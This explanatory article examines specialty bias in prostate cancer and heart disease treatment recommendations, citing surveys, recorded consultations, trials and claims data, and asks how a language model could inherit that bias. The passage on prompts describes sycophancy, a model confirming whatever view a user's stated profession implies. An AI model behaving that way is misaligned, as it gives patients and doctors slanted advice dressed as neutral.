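# Specialty bias in AI advice: do models inherit specialists' preference for their own treatments?

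## What is specialty bias, and how could an AI acquire it?

Specialty bias is a professional's tendency to recommend the service their own specialty supplies, beyond what the evidence and the client's wishes justify. Early prostate cancer is the standard example because two kinds of doctor treat it. Urologists can surgically remove the prostate, while radiation oncologists irradiate the tumour.

Suppose a 62-year-old man's biopsy shows localized prostate cancer, meaning cancer that has not spread beyond the gland. A urologist recommends surgery, and a radiation oncologist recommends radiation. *Two Specialists, Two Recommendations* (Delaney, Sisco-Taylor and colleagues, 2022) studied recordings of 108 American men who each saw both kinds of specialist. For 14 of them, the urologist's top recommendation was surgery alone and the radiation oncologist's was radiation alone. The 62-year-old then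 types his age and test results into a chatbot and asks what he should do.

A chatbot may favor surgery or radiation for prostate cancer even though it performs neither. It learned about the disease partly from what urologists and radiation oncologists have written, and people scored its answers during training. It may have picked up the writers' and scorers' preferences along with their knowledge.

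### Money, skill and error

The last part of the definition is the hardest to apply. A urologist who recommends surgery to a man who wants the tumour out of his body is following the man's wishes. A single recommendation also can't establish a tendency, which shows only across many similar clients. The definition applies outside medicine too, for example to a trial lawyer who steers clients towards court when a settlement would serve them just as well.

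Specialty bias is a doctor's lean towards recommending their own treatment, whatever the cause. Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel (2016), in *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust*, noted that earlier research on disclosing bias had dealt almost exclusively with financial conflicts of interest, and treated specialty bias as another type. In a financial conflict, the doctor stands to gain money. One example is self-referral, in which a doctor sends a patient to a service in which that doctor has a financial interest. Money may be one cause of specialty bias, but a surgeon on a flat salary could still favour surgery after twenty years of doing little else. A language model collects no fee for an operation, so it cannot share the surgeon's financial motive, but it could still reproduce the surgeon's pattern of recommendations.

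Justified expertise is harder to separate from bias, since specialists do know their own treatment best. *Surgeon Preferences*, a University of Texas summary of surveys, covers the reasons surgeons gave for their recommendations when the evidence showed no benefit from operating. Among the most popular were "works in my hands", familiarity with the treatment, and what a mentor had taught them. "Works in my hands" can be a good reason. If one surgeon's patients have unusually few complications, an operation by that surgeon may be the better choice, whatever the average result in trials. But if a chatbot picks up skilled surgeons' confidence in an operation and passes it on to a man whose local surgeon rarely does it, their skill no longer justifies the preference.

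Unlike bias, plain error has no consistent direction. A doctor who misreads a biopsy gives bad advice, but such mistakes should push some patients towards surgery and others away from it. The distinction is less clear when doctors in the same specialty tend to make the same error. Delaney and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which most urologists believed that surgery gave better survival than radiotherapy, while most radiation oncologists rated the two equal. A mistaken belief like this may itself cause the bias.

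### Where bias can be measured

An orthopaedic surgeon who recommends surgery for every broken hip shows no bias, because everyone else would recommend it too. For this reason, the Dartmouth Atlas Project, which maps how medical practice varies across the United States, uses hip fracture as the contrast case in *Preference-sensitive care*. It found that rates of hip fracture repair differ little from region to region, while rates of back surgery are more than seven times as variable. To detect specialty bias, a researcher needs a choice on which neutral advisers would disagree.

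One such situation is equipoise, when nobody knows any option to be better overall for the patient. The term comes from the ethics of clinical trials, where doctors may let chance assign a treatment only if they are not knowingly giving some patients the worse one. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, argued that this rule was usually read too strictly, as requiring exactly balanced evidence, a balance that the slightest new data would upset. Freedman instead proposed "clinical equipoise", which holds as long as the expert community has reached no consensus and each camp accepts that the other has evidence on its side. Individual doctors can then hold firm preferences without ending the equipoise. *Evidence-based uncertainty*, a recent article, notes that clinicians are rarely neutral in practice, and that experience, preliminary data and reasoning about the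 disease all influence their preferences.

Under clinical equipoise, a urologist can reasonably prefer surgery, so a single recommendation for it cannot prove bias. But the evidence cannot explain a preference that depends on the doctor's specialty. If urologists mostly recommend surgery and radiation oncologists mostly recommend radiation for the same patients, something other than their shared evidence is influencing at least one group. The comparison does not show which group is affected, or by how much.

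Specialty bias can also affect preference-sensitive decisions, which are choices between reasonable options that should depend on what the patient or client values. The evidence in such cases may be quite good. The Dartmouth Atlas Project points out that, in trials of surgery for early breast cancer, survival was about the same whether the surgeon removed the whole breast or only the lump. The choice therefore depends on whether a woman minds more about losing the breast or living with the risk that the cancer returns there. The project also describes a Canadian study of people with knee pain. Doctors judged more than ten times as many people suitable for surgery as were actually having it, but only 14% of those judged suitable wanted an operation. A surgeon who recommended surgery to all of them would have followed the clinical criteria but gone against what most of them wanted.

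### The ProtecT trial

Localized prostate cancer involves both conditions, and the evidence for this is unusually strong. Between 1999 and 2009, nine British centres tested 82,429 men aged 50 to 69 for prostate-specific antigen, a blood protein that can signal prostate cancer. Doctors diagnosed localized cancer in 2,664 of them, and 1,643 entered the ProtecT trial, which randomly assigned them to active monitoring, surgery to remove the prostate, or radiotherapy. Active monitoring meant regular blood tests, with treatment available if the results gave cause for concern. Men assigned to radiotherapy also took hormone-suppressing drugs for a few months before and during it. Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) reported the men's outcomes after a median of 15 years.

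| Outcome | Active monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men assigned | 545 | 553 | 545 |
| Died of prostate cancer | 17 (3.1%) | 12 (2.2%) | 16 (2.9%) |
| Died of any cause | 124 (22.8%) | 117 (21.2%) | 115 (21.1%) |
| Cancer spread (metastases) | 51 (9.4%) | 26 (4.7%) | 27 (5.0%) |
| Long-term hormone therapy | 69 (12.7%) | 40 (7.2%) | 42 (7.7%) |

The differences in deaths from prostate cancer could easily be due to chance (P = 0.53), but this does not prove that the three approaches are equally effective. There were only 45 such deaths, so the estimates are imprecise. Compared with monitoring, the data are consistent with anything from surgery cutting the risk by about two thirds to surgery raising it by about 40%. It is more certain that about 97% of men in every group had not died of the disease after 15 years.

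The trial's other outcomes show why the choice depends on the man's values. Surgery and radiotherapy each halved the rate at which the cancer spread, so a man who fears spread has a reason to choose treatment, while one who cares more about urinary, bowel and sexual function has a reason to choose monitoring. Cancer outcomes hardly differ between surgery and radiotherapy, so the choice between those two depends on their side effects and how he feels about them. An adviser who consistently recommends one of the two without asking is relying on something other than this trial. Comparing urologists with radiation oncologists will reveal such a preference, but it will miss any preference they share, such as one for treatment over monitoring.

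The result applies most reliably to men like those in the trial. At diagnosis, about 77% of them appeared to have low-risk disease, though newer methods of grading risk put up to a third in the intermediate or high-risk groups. Recruitment also ended before modern imaging came into use. The evidence is weaker for more advanced disease. Wenzel, Burdenski and colleagues (2025), in *Radical Prostatectomy Versus Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer*, compared 2,685 patients at one German hospital and found no difference in survival or spread after adjusting for age, frailty and tumour type, even among high-risk patients. But the study was not randomised, and its median follow-up was 21 months, which is very short for a disease this slow. The evidence therefore best supports testing for bias, in a doctor or a chatbot, with low- and intermediate-risk cases.

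### How a language model is made

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which its developers train in stages, starting with pretraining. Türkoğlu (2026) explains in *Large Language Models* that the model works through a huge collection of text, predicting each next word or part of a word, while the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. If sentences about the best treatment for localized prostate cancer end in "surgery" more often than in "radiation", the model will tend to predict "surgery" more often too, even though nobody has told it which treatment is best. Coyne (2026) observes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that a model at this stage tends simply to reproduce the patterns in its training data, including biased ones.

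A pretrained model continues text, which doesn't always answer a question. So developers next train it on requests paired with the kind of reply they want. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, hired workers wrote many of these replies.

Next, the model produces several replies to one question, and human raters rank them. One reply might tell the man with prostate cancer that surgery offers the best chance of a cure, while another might set out all three options and ask what matters most to him. When raters disagree about the same replies, developers have to combine their verdicts, for instance by majority.

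Raters cannot score every answer a model will write, so developers use the rankings to train a reward model, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes as a separate network that learns to predict human preferences. The reward model can score answers that no person has seen. In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers limit how far this training can change the language model so that it keeps its command of language.

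Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons. Others replace raters with automatic checks, which work well in competition mathematics, where a program can tell whether the answer is right. A program can't check a choice between surgery and radiation in the same way, so training a model on such choices still depends on someone's judgement.

### Three routes into a model

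Researchers have documented specialty bias in doctors through surveys and recorded consultations. There is less evidence on language models, and most of it is indirect. The routes below are ways a model could acquire the bias, whether or not any model has.

The most obvious way an AI could acquire specialty bias is from the text it learns from. If surgeons write warmly about surgery, a model that predicts their sentences well will have learned that warmth too. But radiation oncologists also publish, and it is hard to predict what a mixture of the two would produce. The two preferences might cancel out. The specialty with more text might prevail, and training on a large amount of text doesn't prevent this. Türkoğlu cites a well-known argument that the way developers collect and filter web text favours views that are already dominant. Or the model might learn both preferences and express whichever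 suits the context.

A model could also acquire specialty bias from the people who rate its answers, and a small group of raters can have a large effect. InstructGPT had about 40 raters, according to Türkoğlu, and for the largest version, training on example answers and ratings took less than 2% of the computing used for pretraining. Yet raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times its size. Coyne argues that where developers treat ratings as evidence about difficult matters, they should favour raters with the relevant expertise. In prostate cancer, those experts are largely urologists and radiation oncologists, so a developer who recruits from only one of the two professions may get its bias along with its knowledge. The same problem can arise when researchers test a finished model. One study in *Abstract Book PART I* (2026),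 from the European radiotherapy society ESTRO, set out to judge six language models on twelve invented prostate cancer cases by how well they agreed with radiation oncologists. By that measure, a model that shared any bias the oncologists had would look more accurate.

The last route, the profession stated in the prompt, needs no training, because a prompt can change what a model does without altering the model itself. Türkoğlu reports that the early model GPT-3 answered 64.3% of a set of trivia questions correctly with no worked examples in its prompt, and 71.2% with some. A profession can enter a prompt as a role prompt, an instruction to answer as, say, a urologist would. It can also enter when users mention their own job, which creates a risk of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated view whether or not it is right. That tendency might extend to views the user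 hasn't stated but the model associates with urologists. This route can operate even in a model with an even-handed default orientation (the direction its advice leans when the prompt gives no role and no patient preference). A urologist and a radiation oncologist could then ask the same chatbot about the same patient and each have their own recommendation confirmed.

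## Do doctors recommend the treatment they provide?

Urologists and radiation oncologists give different advice about the same men with prostate cancer, and each group tends to recommend the treatment it provides. This preference is much stronger among urologists, though, and the two groups recommend active surveillance (the usual American term for active monitoring) about equally often. The evidence comes from surveys, recorded consultations and insurance records. In heart disease, cardiologists also appear to favour their own procedure over surgery.

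### Surveys of specialists

The simplest test is to describe a patient on paper and ask doctors in both specialties what they would recommend. Everyone judges the same patient, so a difference between the specialties cannot come from differences in the patients they see. But an answer on a form has no consequences, and a doctor might advise a real patient differently.

In 1988, researchers asked American specialists what they would choose if they had localized prostate cancer themselves. According to Relias Media's *Comparing Recommendations by Urologists and Radiation Oncologists*, 79% of urologists chose surgery and 92% of radiation oncologists chose external radiation. Most of these doctors therefore seem to have believed in the treatment they offered patients.

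Ten years later, Fowler, Collins and colleagues (2000), in *Comparison of recommendations by urologists and radiation oncologists*, asked specialists about their patients. In 1998 they posted a questionnaire to a random sample of American doctors; 504 urologists (64% of those asked) and 559 radiation oncologists (76%) replied. For men with a moderately aggressive localized tumour who were expected to live more than ten years, 93% of urologists preferred surgery, while 72% of radiation oncologists considered surgery and external radiation equivalent.

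Despite that seemingly neutral answer, the radiation oncologists were more likely to recommend radiation than surgery for most combinations of tumour grade and prostate-specific antigen (PSA) level, just as urologists were more likely to recommend surgery. Relias Media reports that a majority of the radiation oncologists thought surgeons removed too many prostates, and about half thought doctors used radiation too little.

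The specialists did agree about side effects, and both groups said they gave patients similar estimates of the risks. AHRQ's *Urologists and radiation oncologists agree on some aspects of prostate cancer treatment*, a summary from the US health agency that sponsored the survey, notes that both groups thought surgery more likely than radiotherapy to cause incontinence and sexual problems. So urologists' preference for surgery did not come from a belief that it was gentler. As tumour grade and PSA rose, urologists began to recommend radiation more often than surgery.

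*Specialty bias in treatment recommendations and quality of life* (Kim, Gross and colleagues, 2014), a later American survey, also found a wide gap. The researchers wrote to 1,366 specialists, and just over half of each specialty replied. The questions varied the patient's PSA and Gleason score, which rates how aggressive a tumour is from 2 to 10. For a man with a PSA of 4 to 10 and a Gleason score of 7, 87.5% of urologists recommended surgery, against 20.9% of radiation oncologists. For a man with a PSA above 20 and a Gleason score of 8 to 10, the figures were 35.2% and 0.2%. The gap was about half as wide for the more dangerous cancer, mainly because urologists recommended surgery much less often.

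Kim and colleagues also found that each specialty thought its own treatment led to better survival, at every level of risk, and to less urinary incontinence. Surgery and radiation cannot each cause less incontinence than the other, so at least one specialty was wrong on average. In 1998, both groups thought surgery carried the greater risk. The difference may reflect a change in opinion or only a change in the questions.

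In *Specialty Biases Influence Recommended Treatment Strategies for Patients With High-Risk Prostate Cancer*, Kishan, Duchesne and colleagues (2016) surveyed 846 radiation oncologists and 407 urologists online about initial and later treatment. Radiation oncologists were keener than urologists on precautionary radiation after surgery, and if a patient's PSA rose, they would start radiation at a lower PSA level. When cancer came back after radiotherapy, urologists were more likely to recommend removing the prostate or freezing the tumour, while radiation oncologists were more likely to recommend more radiation. The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for nationality, training level, practice setting and how much of each doctor's work was prostate cancer.

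Kishan and colleagues concluded that doctors favoured treatments they could deliver whether or not high-level evidence supported the recommendation. If so, equipoise cannot fully explain the disagreement, because some of it occurred where good evidence was available. But their conference abstract gave significance levels and no percentages, so it shows that the specialties differed but not by how much. Doctors with strong opinions on the subject may also have been more willing to fill in the online survey.

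All these surveys came before the ProtecT trial published its ten-year results in 2016. When specialists answered them, no large randomised trial had compared surgery with radiotherapy over that long a period. Their opinions may have moved closer together since.

### Two consultations with the same man

Recordings show what doctors tell real patients. Delaney and colleagues studied 108 men with low- or intermediate-risk cancer who attended two clinics at one Midwestern university hospital between 2010 and 2014. Researchers used the transcripts to rank surgery, radiation and active surveillance by how favourably each doctor presented them. Options could tie, and every option in first place counted as a recommendation. Two people separately coded 50 of the transcripts and reached almost the same rankings (0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

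| Recommended as the best or joint best option | Urologists | Radiation oncologists |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 79% | 57% |
| Radiation | 31% | 68% |
| Active surveillance | 31% | 35% |

The differences on surgery and radiation were much too large to explain by chance (P < 0.001 for each), but the small difference on surveillance could easily be due to chance (P = 0.33).

The two doctors' recommendations matched exactly for only 33 of the 108 men (30.6%). In 11 of those cases, both recommended surveillance alone. The 30.6% figure overstates the disagreement because it counts partial overlap as a mismatch. For 23 men, the urologist recommended surgery alone while the radiation oncologist presented surgery and radiation as equally good, so both doctors would have supported a choice of surgery. For 14 men (13%), one doctor recommended surgery and the other recommended radiation.

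Differences between patients cannot explain these results, because each man saw both doctors. Agreement was no more common for particular ages or tumour grades. Delaney and colleagues argue that the patients' wishes probably did not drive the recommendations either, since two doctors following the same man's wishes should have given him the same advice. That is plausible but not certain, because a man may change his mind between appointments, or tell a surgeon he wants the tumour out and then ask a radiation oncologist how to avoid an operation. Still, Angela Fagerlin, who co-wrote the study, said in Urology Times' *Urologists and radiation oncologists often differ in prostate cancer treatment recommendations* that in the visits her team had recorded, "there's not a lot of talking about the patients."

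The advice came from 55 clinicians at one hospital, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. Most of the men were white and had a college degree, and all had received a booklet to help them decide, which may have changed what they asked. The comparison between specialties is more reliable than the exact figures because the data for both specialties came from the same men.

Medical records showed which treatment 105 of the men had. Sixty-two (59%) had one that both doctors had recommended, 22 had one that only the radiation oncologist had recommended, 15 had one that only the urologist had recommended, and six had one that neither had recommended. At the time of their biopsy, before they knew they had cancer, only 16% of the men had favoured surgery and 36% had no clear preference. In the end 44% had surgery, more than had either alternative. The diagnosis itself, and not only the doctors'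 advice, may have changed their minds. But Delaney and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the urologist's recommendation predicted a man's treatment and the man's own preference did not.

Daskivich, Naser-Tavakolian and colleagues (2024), in *Variation in communication of side effects in prostate cancer treatment consultations*, found that doctors were fairly forthcoming about the harms of their own treatments, though one might expect a biased doctor to say little about them. They transcribed 50 first consultations at a Los Angeles hospital with three urologists, three radiation oncologists and three medical oncologists (who treat cancer with drugs). For each main side effect of a treatment under discussion, they noted whether the doctor gave any figure for how common it was.

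| Side effects left without a figure | Urologists | Radiation oncologists | Medical oncologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of surgery | 47% | 75% | 100% |
| Of radiation | 90% | 71% | 100% |

Urologists gave figures for the side effects of surgery more often than radiation oncologists did, and the reverse was true for radiation. The most likely reason is that doctors know the numbers for their own treatment best. This is evidence against the idea that specialists conceal the harms of their own treatments, at least at this hospital.

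It does not show that they gave a balanced account, because patients can find a figure reassuring. One doctor told a patient that his chance of regaining normal urinary and sexual function within a year of surgery was "upwards of like 90%". A man who hears that, and hears only that radiation "can cause" bladder trouble, has learned more about the risks of surgery than of radiation but may still favour surgery. The 75% for radiation oncologists also rests on little data, because they discussed surgery in only eight of the consultations.

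### The bias is stronger on one side

In the recordings that Delaney and colleagues studied, urologists favored their own treatment more strongly than radiation oncologists did. Urologists recommended surgery 48 percentage points more often than radiation, while radiation oncologists recommended radiation only 11 points more often than surgery. More than half the time, radiation oncologists presented surgery as at least as good as any other option. This fits the 1998 survey, in which most radiation oncologists called the two treatments equivalent.

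Radiation oncologists look much less even-handed in the survey by Kim and colleagues, where about a fifth recommended surgery for the man with a Gleason score of 7. The question format may explain part of the difference. A doctor who regards two treatments as equal can say so in conversation, but will probably name the familiar one if a survey seems to require a single answer. Anyone testing a chatbot faces the same problem, because a slight preference can look firm when the question requires one recommendation and can be hidden when it allows "either".

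The radiation oncologists' milder lean has at least two possible explanations. Their view may have been closer to what ProtecT later found, or they may have been responding to what a colleague had already said. In the study by Delaney and colleagues, the urologist who performed the biopsy telephoned the patient with his diagnosis and briefly discussed his options. A radiation oncologist who then met a patient already thinking about surgery might have hesitated to argue against it. The recordings are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

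Whatever its cause, this imbalance could affect what a language model learns. If urologists press for surgery while radiation oncologists mostly say that either treatment will do, an equal mix of their views leans towards surgery. This is a prediction from how doctors talk and fill in forms, and a model's actual training text may have a different balance.

Active surveillance fits the pattern less well. Each group recommended it to about a third of the men in the recordings, though both would be expected to neglect it if doctors recommended only what they could do to a patient. *Specialty differences in treatment recommendations for low-risk prostate cancer* (Xu, Woo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 225 urologists and 95 radiation oncologists in Michigan and Georgia, with a response rate of 36%. Urologists were more likely to recommend surveillance, especially to men who had little fear of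 their cancer progressing, a result that a bias towards surgery would not produce.

But specialists also provide surveillance: 99% of urologists and 95% of radiation oncologists in the same survey said they did so themselves. Since neither group has to refer patients elsewhere for it, there is little reason to expect a preference for their own services to create a large gap between them. Recommendations also varied with other characteristics of the doctor and patient. Doctors in Georgia recommended surveillance less often than those in Detroit, and doctors with more years in practice recommended it less often than those with fewer. Both specialties were less likely to recommend it to younger men and to Black men.

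The older evidence also shows that the two specialties shared a preference for aggressive treatment, which a comparison between them would miss. In 1998, according to AHRQ, fewer than a quarter of either group would have recommended watchful waiting even for tumours with a Gleason score of 3, although men with such tumours appeared to live a normal lifespan without aggressive treatment. American practice has since changed. WebWire's *How have diagnostic and treatment decisions for prostate cancer changed*, a press release from October 2026, describes a broad move towards surveillance for low-risk disease. A model trained on several decades of medical writing will have both the old advice and the new in its training data.

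### The specialist seen and the treatment received

Insurance records cover far more patients than any set of recordings. They show which doctors a man saw and which treatment he received, but not what the doctors recommended. *Physician visits prior to treatment for clinically localized prostate cancer* (Jang and colleagues, 2010) linked US cancer registries to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. The study included 85,088 men aged 65 or over who were diagnosed with localized prostate cancer between 1994 and 2002. Half had seen only urologists, and 44% had seen both a urologist and a radiation oncologist.

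Treatment differed sharply between these groups. Among men aged 65 to 69, 70% of the 12,248 who saw only a urologist had surgery, while 78% of the 10,064 who saw both specialists had radiotherapy, according to Prescrire, a French drug and treatment bulletin. But across all ages, 34% of the men who saw only a urologist had surgery, ecancer reports. Jang said at a conference that urologists "rarely perform radical prostatectomy" on men whose age limits their life expectancy, Patient Care reported.

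The 70% and 78% figures, which run in opposite directions, may reflect choices patients made before the consultation, so the gap between them should not be treated as a measure of bias. A man who has already decided on radiotherapy will normally see a radiation oncologist before treatment, because radiation oncologists deliver it. Prescrire similarly notes that well-informed patients may have picked their specialist to suit the treatment they wanted. But it also cites evidence that whether a urologist referred a man to a radiation oncologist depended more on the urologist's own views and the distance to the nearest radiotherapy centre than on the man's condition. If distance decides whether a man gets a second consultation, the consultation itself probably has some effect on which treatment he chooses.

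Urology Times described a study of more than 37,000 American patients in which referral to a radiation oncologist was the strongest predictor of having radiotherapy. Some of that association is unavoidable, because patients need the referral to get the treatment.

Researchers in Ontario tried to make the groups more comparable. *The effect of selection and referral biases* describes 5,708 pairs of men, matched on their tumours and personal characteristics, in which one man had seen a radiation oncologist before treatment and the other had seen only a urologist. Among men with low-risk cancer, 56.1% of those who had seen a radiation oncologist had surgery or radiotherapy within a year of diagnosis, against 13.3% of the others. Among men with intermediate- or high-risk cancer, it was 88.6% against 65.9%. A second opinion was therefore associated with more treatment, even for the men who needed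 it least. But the researchers could match men only on what was in the records. A urologist has little reason to refer a man who has already settled on surveillance, and the records did not include which men had. The researchers warned about selection, referral and patients' preferences.

It is more useful to compare patients by the doctor who diagnosed them, since most men will see that doctor before they have a treatment in mind. MD Anderson's *Study finds diagnosing physicians influence treatment decisions for prostate cancer patients* reports such a comparison for low-risk cancer. Men whose diagnosing urologist also treated the disease were more likely to be treated, and those who were treated were more likely to receive a type of treatment their urologist used. For example, patients of urologists who billed for external radiation were more likely to receive it. These differences are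 between doctors in the same specialty, which suggests that the treatments an individual doctor provides matter as well as the doctor's specialty. Men could still have chosen their urologist by reputation, but they are less likely to have already decided on a treatment than the Medicare patients who saw a radiation oncologist.

None of these records alone would establish that specialists favour their own treatments. They are stronger evidence alongside the recordings, in which the same men heard different advice. The claims data make it more plausible that such advice affects large numbers of patients, though they don't show how many would have chosen differently.

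### Stents and bypass surgery

When the arteries that supply the heart become narrow, a surgeon can sew in a blood vessel to carry blood around the blockage, which is called bypass surgery. Or a cardiologist can open the artery from inside with a catheter, a thin tube threaded through a blood vessel, usually leaving a small mesh tube called a stent to hold it open. This is called percutaneous coronary intervention, or PCI. Before either treatment, a cardiologist uses a catheter to take pictures of the arteries and often advises on what to do next.

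MDedge's *PCI and CABG use and abuse* discusses a study of treatment recommendations at 19 hospitals in New York State between 2005 and 2007. Of 16,142 patients with coronary artery disease, 10,333 got their final recommendation from the cardiologist in the catheterization laboratory. The researchers compared these recommendations with guidelines from the two main American heart associations. The prostate studies had no such outside standard. With one, the researchers could check in which direction the recommendations departed from the guidelines.

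When cardiologists departed from the guidelines, they mostly favoured PCI, and did so too consistently for simple error to explain. The guidelines indicated bypass surgery for 1,337 patients, but cardiologists recommended it to only 712 of them (53%) and recommended PCI to 455 (34%). When the guidelines indicated PCI, cardiologists recommended it to 94% of patients.

The patients most like a man choosing between surgery and radiation are those for whom the guidelines supported either procedure. They made up 17% of the group, or roughly 1,750 people. Cardiologists recommended PCI to 93% of them and bypass surgery to 5%. Patients' wishes could explain some of this, since many people would reasonably prefer a catheter in an artery to open-heart surgery. But those wishes may not explain a ratio of almost nineteen to one, and the study had no comparison group of surgeons advising the same patients.

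There is a similar problem with the patients who should have had surgery according to the guidelines. MDedge points out that the researchers identified these patients from images of their arteries alone. A patient's cardiologist might have known that the patient was too frail for surgery or had refused it, in which case recommending PCI would have been sensible.

Cardiologists were also more likely to recommend PCI if their hospital offered it than if it only did the diagnostic imaging. This is harder to explain by patients' wishes, because a patient's dislike of surgery should not depend on the hospital's equipment. The two kinds of hospital may have treated different patients, but we would expect this result if doctors tend to recommend what is available where they work.

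European guidelines from 2010 advised doctors to consider surgery first for patients with severe coronary disease. MDedge reports that at one British centre, a year after those guidelines took effect, 29% of planned PCI procedures were on patients who might have benefited more from bypass surgery. A multispecialty team had discussed only 17% of those cases. In the rest, a surgeon may have had no say in the decision, and the patient may never have heard a surgeon's argument for operating.

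## Is the cause money, training or the patients they see?

Money influences which treatments specialists recommend, but it cannot be the only cause because doctors also favour particular treatments when their fees don't depend on the choice. Training and familiarity probably explain some of the rest. Many patients also see a specialist whose treatment they already wanted, which can make an unbiased doctor look biased. And some doctors have good reason to trust a treatment whose results they have seen.

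### Urologists who bought radiation equipment

American law generally bars doctors from referring Medicare patients for services in which they have a financial interest. But an exception lets urology practices own equipment for intensity-modulated radiation therapy (IMRT), which shapes the radiation to fit the tumour and spares more of the surrounding tissue. IMRT is among the most expensive treatments for prostate cancer, and a practice that owns the equipment earns money when its urologists refer patients for it.

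Jean Mitchell of Georgetown University used Medicare claims from 2005 to 2010 to compare 35 private urology groups that acquired intensity-modulated radiation therapy (IMRT) with 35 similar groups that did not. The ASCO Post's *Urologist Ownership of Intensity-Modulated Radiation Therapy Services Significantly Increases Use of Treatment* gives the share of newly diagnosed men who had each treatment before and after the first 35 groups acquired IMRT.

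| Treatment | Owners, before | Owners, after | Non-owners, before | Non-owners, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMRT | 13.1% | 32.3% | 14.3% | 15.6% |
| Brachytherapy (radioactive material placed in the prostate) | 18.6% | 5.6% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| Hormone therapy | 16.5% | 8.4% | 15.6% | 11.4% |
| Surgery | 17.7% | 16.6% | 21.9% | 23.8% |
| Active surveillance | 26.7% | 27.0% | 26.1% | 27.4% |

IMRT use rose by 19.2 percentage points among owners and by 1.3 points among non-owners. Anything that changed for all urologists in those years, such as new guidelines, should have affected both groups, so the 17.9-point difference is an estimate of the effect of ownership. Statistical adjustment reduced the estimate only to 16.4 points.

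This comparison separates money from specialty because the doctors were urologists throughout. Buying the equipment changed what they earned from radiation but not how they had trained. Radiation belongs to another specialty, so loyalty to their own specialty cannot explain why they used it more.

The owners' use of surgery fell only slightly, and most of the extra IMRT seems to have replaced brachytherapy and hormone therapy. If fees were the only reason urologists favoured surgery, a profitable alternative should have drawn more men away from it. But Medicare patients are mostly over 65, and many are too old for the operation, so there were fewer surgical patients to draw away.

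NEJM Journal Watch points out that Mitchell did not assess whether IMRT was appropriate for the men who had it, and did not adjust for patients who preferred a practice offering both urology and radiation. The American Society for Radiation Oncology, whose members compete with urologists for this work, paid for the study.

The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found much the same in *Higher Use of Costly Prostate Cancer Treatment by Providers Who Self-Refer* (2013). Doctors who began to self-refer in 2008 or 2009 sent 37.0% of their patients diagnosed in 2007 for IMRT, and 54.2% of those diagnosed in 2009. Among doctors who never self-referred, the share rose only from 31.4% to 33.1%. Patients' age, health and location did not explain the gap.

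Urologists' associations objected that the total number of IMRT sessions had stayed flat, so treatment had only moved from hospitals to doctors' offices. GAO replied that new diagnoses had fallen by about 20%, so a larger share of patients was having IMRT. The associations also suggested that patients of self-referring groups had easier access to a radiation oncologist. Patients of self-referring groups that covered many specialties probably had the same access, but only 36% of them had IMRT, compared with 52% in groups made up mostly of urologists and cancer doctors. Money doesn't easily explain the lower figure either, because those groups also had a financial interest in IMRT. Perhaps the incentive was weaker where more doctors shared the income.

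One urology practice near Philadelphia examined its own records and found that investing in intensity-modulated radiation therapy had not affected how often its patients had radiation. *The Impact of Financial Interest in Intensity-Modulated Radiation Therapy* (Liu, Zola and colleagues, 2012) compared 198 men diagnosed in the year before the investment with 146 diagnosed in the year after. Radiation use was 20.7% before and 20.6% after. Liu and colleagues had a stake in the answer, and they acknowledged that the study was too small to settle the question. Among men over 70 with a Gleason score of 7, radiation use rose from 41% to 68%. They attributed this to a single patient, since 12 men had radiation before and 13 after. But the group had shrunk from 29 men to 19, and the number having surgery had fallen from 16 to 3. With so few men, these changes could still be due to chance.

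*The immediate effects of private equity acquisition of urology practices* also found no clear change in treatment after investors bought practices. But the study had only 409 men in the acquired practices, and a new owner does not necessarily change what a doctor earns from each treatment.

Money and other features of a practice may matter most when the medical case for treatment is weakest. Krampe, Kaufman and colleagues (2023), in *Health care delivery system contributions to management of newly diagnosed prostate cancer*, studied how much treatment rates varied between urology practices for 62,507 Medicare patients. Among men unlikely to die of another illness within ten years, patient and practice characteristics together explained 13% of that variation. Among men very likely to die of something else, who have the least to gain from treatment, they explained 41%, and patient characteristics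 alone explained only 8%. The practice characteristics included ownership of radiation equipment, but also practice type and local competition, so these figures do not isolate the effect of money.

### Doctors on a salary

If fees fully explained specialty bias, salaried doctors would not show it. Salaried doctors seem to treat less. *Surgical Low-Value Care Between Fee-For-Service and Salaried Health Care Systems* compared two parts of the US military health system and found that operations of little benefit were significantly more common in the part that paid doctors for each service. In the Netherlands, *The effect of physician remuneration on regional variation in hospital treatments* found that when 1% more patients in an area saw fee-earning specialists instead of salaried ones, cataract treatments rose by about 0.27%. But both studies counted procedures, so neither shows whether a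 salaried surgeon still prefers surgery to radiation.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs pays its hospital doctors salaries. For *Physician Recommendations Trump Patient Preferences in Prostate Cancer Treatment Decisions* (2017), Scherr, Fagerlin and colleagues recorded appointments with urologists at four of its hospitals. Most of the urologists were still in specialist training. Among 211 men whose eventual treatment was known, the urologists favoured surgery or radiation for 118 and surveillance for 37, and were neutral about the rest. Their advice depended heavily on age and Gleason score and was unrelated to the men's stated preferences. Fewer than 15% of appointments touched on the patient's interest in sex, although treatment can damage sexual function. Urologists can evidently ignore a patient's values even when no fee depends on their advice. But the study counted surgery and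 radiation together, so its results cannot show whether these urologists favoured their own operation.

Money also has little to do with what doctors would want for themselves. For *Are treatment strategies of urologic oncologists influenced by the opinions of their colleagues?*, Moore, O'Sullivan and Tannock (1990) wrote to 227 British, Canadian and American specialists who had already said how they would want to be treated for various urological cancers. They showed the specialists how much their colleagues disagreed and asked again. Most kept their original choice. Only 29% would have entered a trial of the two most popular treatments as patients, though 45% would have offered such a trial to their patients.

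Specialists may also differ in what they want a treatment to achieve. In *Benefit from preoperative radiotherapy in rectal cancer treatment*, radiation oncologists gave more weight to controlling the tumour than other cancer doctors did, possibly because radiation offers that control. So two doctors could agree on every figure and still recommend different treatments.

### How doctors describe the options

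A doctor recruiting patients for a randomised trial has a reason to be even-handed. Patients will join only if they are willing to have either treatment, so a doctor who makes one sound better has a harder time recruiting.

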